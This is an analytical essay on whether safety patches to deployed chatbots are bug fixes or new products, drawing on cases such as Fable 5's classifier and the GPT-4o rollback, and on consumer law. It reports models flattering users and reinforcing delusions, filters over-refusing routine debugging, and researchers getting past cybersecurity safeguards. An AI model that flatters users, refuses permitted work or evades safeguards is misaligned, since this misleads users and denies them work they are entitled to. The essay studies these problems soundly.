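# Is a Safety Patch to a Deployed AI Model a Bug Fix or a New Product?

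## How a deployed model is changed after release

A deployed AI model is a model in public use, together with the instructions, filters, routing and tools through which people reach it. Companies keep changing these models after release. Some of these changes are safety patches, whose stated aim is to prevent harm. A safety patch can also remove something a paying customer relied on, and people then disagree about whether the company repaired its product or replaced it with a different one.

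Suppose a programmer subscribes to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. On 11 June 2026 she asks its newest model, Claude Fable 5, to find a bug in her code, and it does. Anthropic takes the model offline the next day and brings it back on 1 July. When she sends the same request again, she sees a notice that Fable 5 cannot answer, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, replies instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety patch to a deployed model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It then trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding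 and debugging.

On one reading, Anthropic fixed a bug. It had released Fable 5 with strict limits on cybersecurity work, someone found a way around them, and the company blocked it. The programmer bought a model with those limits and still has one. On the other reading, she bought a model that debugged her code and now pays for one that sometimes won't, under the same name. The technique produced behaviour that the safeguards were supposed to block, which supports the first reading. But by Anthropic's own account that behaviour was routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which supports the second.

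### The parts a company can change

Several components turn a subscriber's message into a reply. The company's software prefaces the message with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the subscriber does not normally see. A router may choose which of several models will answer. Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems, inspect the request and the output and can block either. The chosen model computes its reply using its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. If it has tools, it can also search the web, run code or send email.

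*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) places the weights in a "model layer" and prompts, classifiers, routing and tools in a "system layer". The distinction is useful because changes to the two layers differ so much in cost and speed.

Changing a model's weights is usually the slow way to update it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers train a base model on examples of ideal answers. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, merges them into one model, and puts that model through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with staff and a trial with a small number of users.

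The effects of new training are hard to confine. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they appear to have produced a model that flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so undoing the update was much quicker than making it. The full rollback took around 24 hours.

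Late on the Sunday night, before the rollback began, OpenAI made a faster fix by editing the system prompt. Willison (2025) linked to a comparison of the two versions; the old one included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". An edit of this kind needs no training and can take effect within hours.

Prompts do little to fix some problems, though. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that a fixed instruction to generate safe responses made only a marginal difference to how often models produced toxic text. They propose a patch that falls between a prompt and retraining. It is a block of numbers, as long as fifty tokens (the word-pieces a model reads), placed before the numerical form of the user's text. Training adjusts only this block and leaves the original model unchanged. The block is first trained to make the model imitate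 a safer model's answers. It is then trained on pairs of answers to the same request, with the safer model's answer marked as better and the original model's as worse.

For a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, *P* adds 0.003% more parameters, or roughly 200,000 numbers. The patched models came close to the safer ones on toxicity and gender bias while staying about as fluent. All of them were small and are now old, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading model. The case for the method also partly assumes that vendors release major versions only once or twice a year. That no longer describes OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to its *Changelog*.

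A classifier is a separate system, so a company can retrain it without changing the main model. Anthropic announced the new Fable 5 classifier eighteen days after the government's order. The drawback of this approach is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin by setting its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

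A patch to a safeguard can restore abilities to users as well as remove them. Fable 5 came out with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

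Changing the routing takes little work if a suitable model is already running. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, even if the user had picked a different model. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. A month later, OpenAI changed both weights and routing in one patch. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it retrained a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognise signs of distress and began routing some of the sensitive conversations to it.

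Tools can change even faster. Since 30 October 2026, developers who build agents on OpenAI's service have been able to replace the tools in a running session, and OpenAI applies some of those changes at the model's next step. Subscribers also lose tools for reasons unrelated to safety. When OpenAI adjusted the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it also removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from that model.

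### Three kinds of safety patch

What the subscriber notices is a change in behaviour, and safety patches change behaviour in three main ways.

Some changes after release add refusals. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the limit applies even to details available elsewhere online and whatever the user's reason for asking, so it affects historians as well as people planning attacks.

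Others change the model's personality, including its warmth, its tone, and how readily it agrees. OpenAI's reversal of the flattering version of GPT-4o is the standard example. These changes don't make any particular request fail, but they may make every conversation feel different. Many personality changes have no safety purpose. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI rewrote a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

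The third kind of change tightens the permissions of an agent, a model that acts on the user's behalf. An agent that used to send email on its own might now need the user's approval first, or might lose access to email altogether. The user can probably still get the email sent, but she can no longer leave the agent to work unattended.

Each of these kinds of change can be made at more than one layer. A new refusal may come from retrained weights or from a classifier, and the two can look the same to a user. Anthropic's developer interface reports both as a "refusal", but adds a field naming the classifier when one was responsible. The layer a company changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the user has lost.

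### Patches, replacements and retirements

A patch changes a model that remains available under the same name. A replacement substitutes a different model, and a retirement withdraws the model. OpenAI classifies every model it offers to developers as active, deprecated (still usable, with its retirement announced) or shut down.

Companies usually announce a model's retirement date in advance. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Developers using its older image models got about six months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Retirement and replacement often happen together. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. Patches can come with much less notice. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the effect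 to be fairly subtle.

The border between a patch and a new product is blurred in practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered developers a model under the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in that time. Developers who kept using the name got each new release without having to switch models.

### Snapshots and aliases

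The DeepSeek name is an alias, meaning that the provider can change which version it refers to. A snapshot is one fixed version, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI describes chat-latest as a snapshot, but it is an alias in the sense used here because the company regularly moves the name to a newer model, most recently on 24 November 2026. OpenAI advises developers to use its named GPT-6.2 models for finished products.

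Developers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. They can pin a snapshot, a fixed version of the model, by naming it in each request, and should then keep getting that version until the provider shuts it down. A chat subscriber picks a product name from a menu, and the company decides which version, system prompt and router to use for that product. Abraham and Bucknall, who scored providers on such practices, found that five of nine document snapshots that developers can pin. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

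Developers can't pin a version that was never released as a snapshot. Before it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT well past the last dated version, and Wu found that it never issued a snapshot of the later one. Pinning also doesn't freeze the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when the company loosened its biology classifier in August 2026, the change applied to its developer platform as well as its chat apps. Developers whose software requested Fable 5 by name therefore got the new classifier too. That change was welcome, but a stricter classifier could be introduced the same way.

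Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot change the downloaded copies, because they run on machines it does not control. The developer can offer a patch, such as the small block of numbers that Arif and colleagues propose, but each person who holds a copy decides whether to apply it.

### Why the label matters

If the programmer lost debugging help as a side effect of a repair to Fable 5, she still has what she paid for and has little ground for a refund. If Anthropic now supplies a lesser product than the one it sold her, she has at least an argument for getting money back. Anthropic's treatment of blocked requests already affects what customers pay, though the sums are small. It does not charge for a cybersecurity request that its classifier stops before any output, but it does charge for a biology request stopped at the same point. The company's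 stated reason is that its biology classifier makes fewer mistakes.

The distinction also matters for notice, because few people expect a warning before a company fixes a fault, but most would want one before it removes a feature they use.

Either label for a patch can add to a company's liability risk. A company that calls its patch a bug fix comes close to admitting that the earlier version was faulty, which could help anyone whom that version harmed. Calling the result a new product avoids the admission but strengthens the complaint of subscribers who preferred the earlier version.

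A new product would ordinarily call for fresh safety tests, while a small repair might not. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current duties to re-evaluate a model apply mainly to its weights. A company could therefore greatly change what users experience through prompts, classifiers or routing without clearly triggering those duties.

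## What makes a behaviour a bug

A bug is a departure from a program's specification, the statement of how it is intended to behave. Two changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in January 2026 show how much the classification depends on intention. Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking could choose how long the model reasoned before it answered. According to OpenAI's release notes, on 10 January the company shortened the reasoning time for the Standard and Light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally shortened it for the Extended setting. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and left Standard shorter than before.

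In January, a user who relied on Standard and one who relied on Extended would have had the same complaint. A bug caused one complaint and a product decision caused the other, but neither user could have known the cause without OpenAI's explanation.

### Corrections and enhancements

Engineers have long sorted changes to released software by purpose. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764, the international standard for software maintenance, defines five classes of change. It classifies corrective and preventive changes as corrections and the other three as enhancements.

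| Class | Purpose of the change | Example from a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Repair a problem that has already appeared | Undoing the flattering GPT-4o update |
| Preventive | Repair a hidden fault before it causes a failure | Blocking an attack that only the company's testers have tried |
| Adaptive | Keep the product usable when its surroundings change | Adding limits that a new law requires |
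| Additive | Add functions | Giving GPT-4o the canvas workspace in 2024 |
| Perfective | Improve existing functions or documentation | Making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |

New refusals can belong to more than one class. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 looks corrective, since researchers had already got past the safeguards. OpenAI's limit on details about past mass attacks is harder to classify. It is corrective if ChatGPT's earlier answers broke a rule that OpenAI already had. But if OpenAI changed its mind about what the rule should be, the limit is an enhancement under the standard, even though historians now get less detail.

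Personality changes are easier to classify. Undoing the GPT-4o update was corrective, and most of OpenAI's other adjustments to tone are perfective. With agents, the class depends on what prompted the change. Suppose a company makes its agent ask before it deletes files. Users lose the same permission whatever the reason, but the change is corrective if the agent has been deleting the wrong files, preventive if testers have shown that it could, and adaptive if criminals have started hiding instructions in web pages that tell agents to delete files.

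None of the five classes covers removing a function that people valued. Enhancements are assumed to leave users better off, and corrections are assumed to take away only what was never supposed to be there.

People often mislabel issue reports even for ordinary software. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked 7,401 resolved reports from the issue trackers of five open-source Java projects, including the Tomcat web server and the Lucene search library. Under their fixed rules, a report counted as a bug only if resolving it required a corrective change to what the code did. Feature requests, improvements to existing functions, documentation changes and internal code cleanup each had a separate category. Herzig classified every report, Just independently reclassified those where Herzig had disagreed with the original label, and the two settled their differences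 together.

Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else. Because of these errors, on average 39% of the files that researchers using the labels would have marked as defective had never contained a bug.

The projects are old and the categories are the researchers' own, so there's no reason to expect the same percentage at an AI company. But the researchers rejected a third of the bug labels even in projects where anyone could read the code and see the change that resolved each report. Someone who reads about a fix in an AI company's release notes has far less information. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o with the phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", which it put in quotation marks, and then admitted that it didn't yet know how to describe in detail the ways the model's answers had changed.

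### People come to rely on bugs

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not its developers promised them in the documentation. Engineers call this Hyrum's law. A common example is a software library that returns a collection of items in no guaranteed order. The order stays the same for years, and programmers write code that works only with that order. When the library's maintainers make an internal improvement, the order changes and that code breaks.

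A chatbot has many observable behaviours, including how long its answers run and how it phrases a refusal. Wu collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that users valued ways of interacting that had formed over long use, which a newer version did not necessarily reproduce. All the posts carried the campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how common such dependence is. But Hyrum's law requires only that somebody depend on a behaviour, and the posts show that quite a few people did.

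A change can therefore fix a real bug and still break something a user has built, because users may rely on behaviour that departs from the specification.

Many software developers use version numbers to warn users when an update could break their software. Under Semantic Versioning, a convention written by the programmer Tom Preston-Werner, a version has three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The developer raises the last number for a backward-compatible bug fix, the middle one for a backward-compatible new function, and the first for a change that could break software built on the documented interface. The scheme only works if the developer has documented an interface.

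Preston-Werner's guidance covers a case that resembles many safety patches. A program no longer matches its documentation, many users have adapted to the mistake, and the developer now wants to correct it. Strictly, the correction is a bug fix and calls for a change to the last part of the version number. But Preston-Werner suggests that raising the first number may be better if the correction would drastically affect those users. On that advice, a safety patch could be a bug fix and still warrant a new major version.

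AI companies' names for models are much less informative. According to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 but kept the old one in its coding product, Codex. OpenAI had to tell the two apart by month of release in its safety report.

A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, wrote fourteen opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Another AI model then played the user for twenty turns, and two research assistants graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions. When the researchers tested the same endpoint in OpenAI's API two months apart, the results reversed completely. The endpoints were aliases, so OpenAI had not promised that they would stay the same,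 but a developer could not have detected the change from the name.

### What counts as a model's specification

Advertising and contract terms make promises to users, but developers describe how a model should behave in most detail in the documents they write to guide their own training. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024. The company wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that one purpose of publishing its intentions is to let outsiders judge whether something a model does is "a bug or a feature".

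The Model Spec assigns each instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), nobody could override root-level rules, which mostly forbade contributing to serious harm. OpenAI set the system-level rules and could vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers or users could explicitly override the defaults below these, and context alone could override the guidelines at the bottom. A user who asked for a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

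OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version keeps the levels of authority but drops most of the style rules, the latter reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. People arguing over whether a change of tone was a bug will therefore have less text to cite.

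Another revision affects agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noted that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as deleting a file or sending an email, from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regretted the move but reported that, according to Claude Opus, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. On paper, however, the move does make a difference. A patch that makes an agent ask before irreversible steps still enforces the default, but one that makes it ask even after the user has told it not to is now harder to describe as a return to the Spec.

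Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It has a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the values and judgement that Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. People can more easily agree that a single answer was wrong if they have a rule to check it against than if they have a description of character, which is more useful for objecting to a pattern, such as a model that has turned preachy.

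Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the description. It says a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model is misaligned in a deep or dangerous way, and it has promised to keep disclosing mismatches in its models' safety reports. OpenAI made a similar admission about the Model Spec in 2025 and repeated it about the new version, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

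OpenAI gives four reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec. It can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. It cannot cover every situation that real users produce. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. Of these, OpenAI calls only the accidental teaching of conflicting behaviour a "serious bug".

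That is narrower than calling any departure from the specification a bug, and it probably has to be. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so some departures are by design. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. If every departure were a bug, GPT-4o would have had bugs in more than a quarter of what they tested. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote later.

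### The bug-fix argument

A company that calls its safety patch a bug fix is relying on an argument like this:

1. The developer specified safe behaviour.
2. The model departed from that specification.
3. The patch reduces the departure.
4. So the patch is a bug fix.

Whether the developer had specified safe behaviour depends on how precise the text was. OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that one reader should be able to write an answer that another can recognise as following or breaking it. "Prevent serious harm" is too vague to meet that standard. Nearly every safety patch serves that aim, so if the aim alone counted as a specification, nearly every safety patch would be a fix by definition, and the test could not distinguish fixes from new products.

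The text must also cover the part of the product that changed. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes only the model, and that the product adds other layers, such as monitoring and policy enforcement. Kirgis and colleagues found that this distinction matters in practice. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, even though OpenAI's documentation led them to assume that the underlying model was the same. When a company patches a classifier, the relevant specification is the company's policy on what the classifier should block, which users may never have seen in full.

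The claim that the model departed from the specification has a timing problem, because the patch came before the published text that best describes it. OpenAI released its patch for users in distress, the retrained GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October 2025. On 27 October, the company extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with new examples of how to acknowledge someone's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs.

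OpenAI may well have had an internal rule earlier, since it says the public Spec can leave out details. In that case the old model broke the rule, though no outsider could have checked. If the rule was new, the old model complied with the Spec at the time, and the patch implemented a new requirement, which engineers would call an enhancement even if people badly needed it.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's policy of resolving serious bugs by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. A company that can change either one can always end up with a compliant model. The policy can reasonably be defended, because rules that nobody could revise would preserve their original mistakes. OpenAI also publishes dated versions of the Spec, so readers can compare the old behaviour with the last version published before anyone complained about it. The patch is a fix if the behaviour broke that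 version, but calling it a fix is somewhat misleading if the behaviour broke only the next one.

Unforeseen harm is an even harder case for the argument. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product matches its requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements were right. A model that harms people in a way nobody anticipated may pass verification but fail validation. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it hadn't seen a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A patch for unforeseen harm adds a missing requirement. One can still call the old model defective, as one would a heater that catches fire in a way its designers never imagined, but that judgement depends on what people may reasonably expect from the product, not on the designers' specification.

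To show that the patch reduces the departure, a company has to count the new errors as well as the old ones. Over-refusal also violates these documents. In one of OpenAI's examples of a violation, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco company starts by questioning the ethics of the business. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats excessive caution as a real drawback. A filter that stops an attack but also blocks ordinary debugging therefore reduces one departure from the specification while adding another.

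A rollback largely avoids this problem. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. Restoring the previous version was very unlikely to create new faults, though it could bring back old ones.

If all of this holds, the patch is a bug fix in the engineer's sense, which concerns only how a product relates to its developer's intentions. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks makers of medical software whether a change only returns a device to its specification, but it has reviewed the device before its sale. An AI company writes its own specification and can revise it at will.

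### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a good test of the argument because OpenAI published two accounts of it within a week. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release note on 25 April, it said GPT-4o was now better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific and mathematical problems. It also mentioned subtle changes that made the model "more proactive" and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes.

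The problem had started in training, when OpenAI added, among other changes, a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

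Before release, the automated evaluations gave no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

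By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday it published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which explained briefly that the update was meant to improve the default personality and that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities.

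The developer and blogger Simon Willison found that post thin. He much preferred the second account, of 2 May, which gave the causes above, and he compared it to the reports engineers write after an outage. Willison called the incident "an AI personality bug". In the second account, OpenAI also described the behaviour as a safety concern, because it could affect users' mental health or encourage emotional over-reliance and risky choices. It committed to blocking future launches over behaviour and personality problems even when the metrics looked good, and to announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

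Engineers often distinguish three things that could be called the bug: the human mistake, the fault it leaves in the product, and the failure users see. Here the failure was the flattery, and the fault was in the weights that the new mix of reward signals had produced. At least two mistakes were behind it, one in designing that mix and one in releasing the model despite the testers' doubts.

The flattery also passes the timing check because, by OpenAI's account, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. In that respect, the case for calling it a bug is stronger than it was for the behaviour behind the distress patch.

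OpenAI's reward signals, however, measured both whether an answer followed the Model Spec and whether users liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch the update based on users' reactions. Measured by user approval, the update did roughly what OpenAI had built it to do. Calling the result a bug means ranking the Model Spec above the measure OpenAI had relied on. OpenAI later did so, and was surely right to, but the case shows that a developer can work to two specifications at once without noticing.

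It is also not obvious which step was the fix. The Sunday-night prompt edit matches the definition of emergency maintenance in ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764, an unscheduled change that keeps a system running until someone can correct it properly. The rollback removed the new fault, and few people can have built much around a version that lasted only a few days. But it restored an earlier version, not necessarily the specified behaviour, since OpenAI had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy before the update.

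Kirgis and colleagues later tested GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface and found about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as in GPT-5, including flattery and the reinforcement of delusions. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o again by then, and the researchers had chosen conversations likely to go badly, so their result doesn't measure the version that users got back in April. It does suggest the problem was wider than one bad update. If so, the more lasting repairs were the sycophancy tests OpenAI added to its release process and the retraining of later models.

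OpenAI was still making those repairs in October 2026. On the day it published the new Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to cut overly flattering language, according to the copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and to those who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the fallback model that takes over when they reach their message limit. Either their main model did not have the fault or OpenAI chose not to repair it there.

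## What the user was promised

Few people read a developer's specification before they subscribe to a chatbot. A patch can therefore bring a model closer to its specification and still take away something the company sold. Whether it does depends on what the company led buyers to expect.

A specification can occasionally become a promise too. A subscriber who read OpenAI's Model Spec before paying could fairly object if ChatGPT later refused something the spec allows. But most subscribers learned about the product from other sources.

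### Where promises come from

A company's boldest promises to users are usually in its advertising. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office included several pages of examples in its *Complaint* (2026). One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, including by diagnosing crop problems. Another showed it pricing products and handling staff issues for a family tamale business. OpenAI described its deep research function as useful for literature reviews and wrote that its agent could "effortlessly" plan and book travel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket.

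Florida picked these examples to show that OpenAI had oversold ChatGPT, so they aren't a fair sample of its advertising. They also concern what ChatGPT can do now, with no mention of how long it will keep doing it.

The description on the order page is narrower, but it is closer to what the customer agreed to buy. Regulators have started to ask how precise that description should be. In September 2025 the Italian competition authority opened an investigation into ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose chatbot, NOVA AI, runs on other companies' models. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority objected that ScaleUp did not disclose essential information about which versions of those models a paid subscription included, so buyers couldn't judge what they would gain by paying.

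ScaleUp resells other companies' models, so the version is an obvious thing to ask about. ChatGPT and Claude already list their models by name, such as GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, but one name can cover several snapshots, and the companies don't promise subscribers any particular one. If regulators made them disclose the snapshot too, it would become part of the product description, and a patch that replaced the snapshot would more clearly change what the customer had bought.

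Companies mostly use their terms of service to withdraw promises, as the current terms below show. Buyers also expect some things that nobody advertised or wrote down. For example, they expect that a chatbot won't encourage them to kill themselves, though few would think to ask about this before subscribing.

### Conformity in EU law

EU law combines all of these in one test, conformity, which requires a digital product to match both its contract and what consumers may reasonably expect. The test comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which has applied since January 2022.

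The Directive does not mention AI, but Hervé Jacquemin, a law professor at the University of Namur, argued that most AI systems supplied to consumers should fall under it. In *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content* (2023), he gave ChatGPT as an example of AI that is itself the thing supplied under a contract.

The Directive also protects users who provide personal data instead of paying money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet its legal duties. Jacquemin's example is a free social network that uses members' data for targeted advertising. By the same logic, the Directive should cover a free ChatGPT user whose personal conversations help to train OpenAI's models. A free user who opts out of training might lose the protection if OpenAI uses her data only to supply the service or meet its legal duties.

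The protection covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. The programmer who lost debugging help in Fable 5 could rely on it if she used Claude for a hobby project, but not for her job.

Article 7 sets out the Directive's "subjective requirements", which depend on the particular contract. The service must match the description in the contract and have the functions and quality that the contract requires. It must suit any special purpose that the consumer mentioned before buying and the company accepted. The company must also supply the instructions, customer assistance and updates that the contract calls for. The rule on special purposes will rarely help chatbot subscribers, because they sign up by clicking a button and have no chance to tell the company what they want the model for.

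The objective requirements in Article 8 apply whatever the contract contains. The service must:

- be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of the same type, taking into account existing law and technical standards;
- have the qualities and performance that are normal for such services and that consumers may reasonably expect, including functionality, continuity and security;
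- come with the accessories and instructions that a consumer may reasonably expect;
- match any trial version that the company offered before the sale.

Under the reasonable-expectation rule, a court must take the company's public statements into account, including its advertising. The company is not bound by a statement if it can show that it neither knew nor could have known about it, that it had corrected the statement before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the decision to buy. For example, Altman's promise in August 2025 to give plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o could hardly have influenced anyone who had subscribed earlier.

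Article 8 supports safety patches as well as complaints about them. Jacquemin thinks a consumer may reasonably expect that a bug will not cause a chatbot to produce illicit content. If so, a model that does produce it because of a bug lacks conformity, and the company must supply the updates needed to restore conformity for as long as the contract runs. On this view, OpenAI probably owed its European subscribers the repair it made to the flattering version of GPT-4o.

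But conformity also depends on functionality, so a patch like the new Fable 5 filter may fix one lack of conformity and create another. Jacquemin adds that necessary updates can be hard to separate from the rest in practice, since a company can put both in the same release.

Comparing a service with others "of the same type" makes the subscriber's argument depend, oddly, on what rival companies do. If one company blocks a harmless kind of request that its rivals still answer, she can point to the rivals as evidence of what is normal. If all the companies tighten their filters in the same month, answering such requests is no longer normal and her argument is weaker, although she has lost just as much.

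Companies can't easily contract out of any of this. A term that reduces the consumer's rights under the Directive does not bind her. An exception applies if she was specifically informed, before the contract began, that a particular characteristic fell short of the objective requirements, and she expressly and separately accepted this. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is neither specific nor separately accepted. Jacquemin also argues that the exception can't cover unpredictable outputs, because nobody can agree to a defect that does not exist yet and that they know nothing about. A company might make the better argument that its warnings at least lower what consumers may reasonably expect, but it is hard to see this working for a defect as serious as coaching someone towards suicide.

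In a dispute over a subscription, the company must prove that the service conformed. This helps users, who usually can't see which component changed or when.

The first remedy is to bring the service into conformity, unless that is impossible or disproportionately expensive. For a safety patch this could mean restoring the flaw that the patch fixed, so a price reduction seems more likely. The reduction is proportionate to the lost value. If a court found that a filter had cut the value of a €20 monthly subscription by a tenth, the subscriber could claim €2 for each month that the problem lasted. She could end the contract and recover the unused part of her payment unless the company proved that the problem was minor. A free user has no price to reduce. She may end the contract even over a minor problem, but she could already do that by closing her account.

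### Warranties in the UK and the US

The UK left the EU before these rules took effect and applies its own Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under section 34, digital content must be of satisfactory quality, meaning the standard a reasonable person would accept given its description, price and other relevant circumstances, including public statements about it. Section 35 requires it to suit any particular purpose the consumer made known to the trader, and section 36 requires it to match the trader's description. The main practical difference from EU law is that consumers generally get these rights only if they paid a price, so someone who provides only personal data does not get them.

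A chatbot could also count as a service under the Act, in which case the company's main duty is to use reasonable care and skill. This is a weaker promise, because a careful company can still supply a disappointing model.

US law divides warranties into express and implied, mostly under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted. A seller's statement of fact, promise, description of the goods or sample creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. General praise does not. Altman's line about PhD-level experts might well count as praise. OpenAI's statement that its agent surpassed human performance on realistic data science tasks, which Florida also quotes, is specific enough to test and would be harder to dismiss as praise.

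The law adds implied warranties even if the seller says nothing. The warranty of merchantability requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement.

American sellers can disclaim implied warranties far more easily than European sellers can avoid conformity requirements. The words "as is" are often enough, and a written disclaimer of merchantability must be conspicuous, which is why such clauses tend to appear in capitals. Express warranties are harder to disclaim, because a court will disregard a disclaimer that it can't reasonably reconcile with what the seller promised. Some states also restrict disclaimers in consumer sales.

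Even without a disclaimer, these rules fit a patched chatbot badly. A US warranty normally concerns the condition of goods at delivery, unless the seller explicitly promised something about their future performance, whereas the EU conformity test for a subscription applies throughout the contract. If a debugging function worked on the day of purchase and disappeared three weeks later, that would be an obvious conformity problem in the EU but a much less obvious breach of an American implied warranty.

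### Is a chatbot a good, a product or a service?

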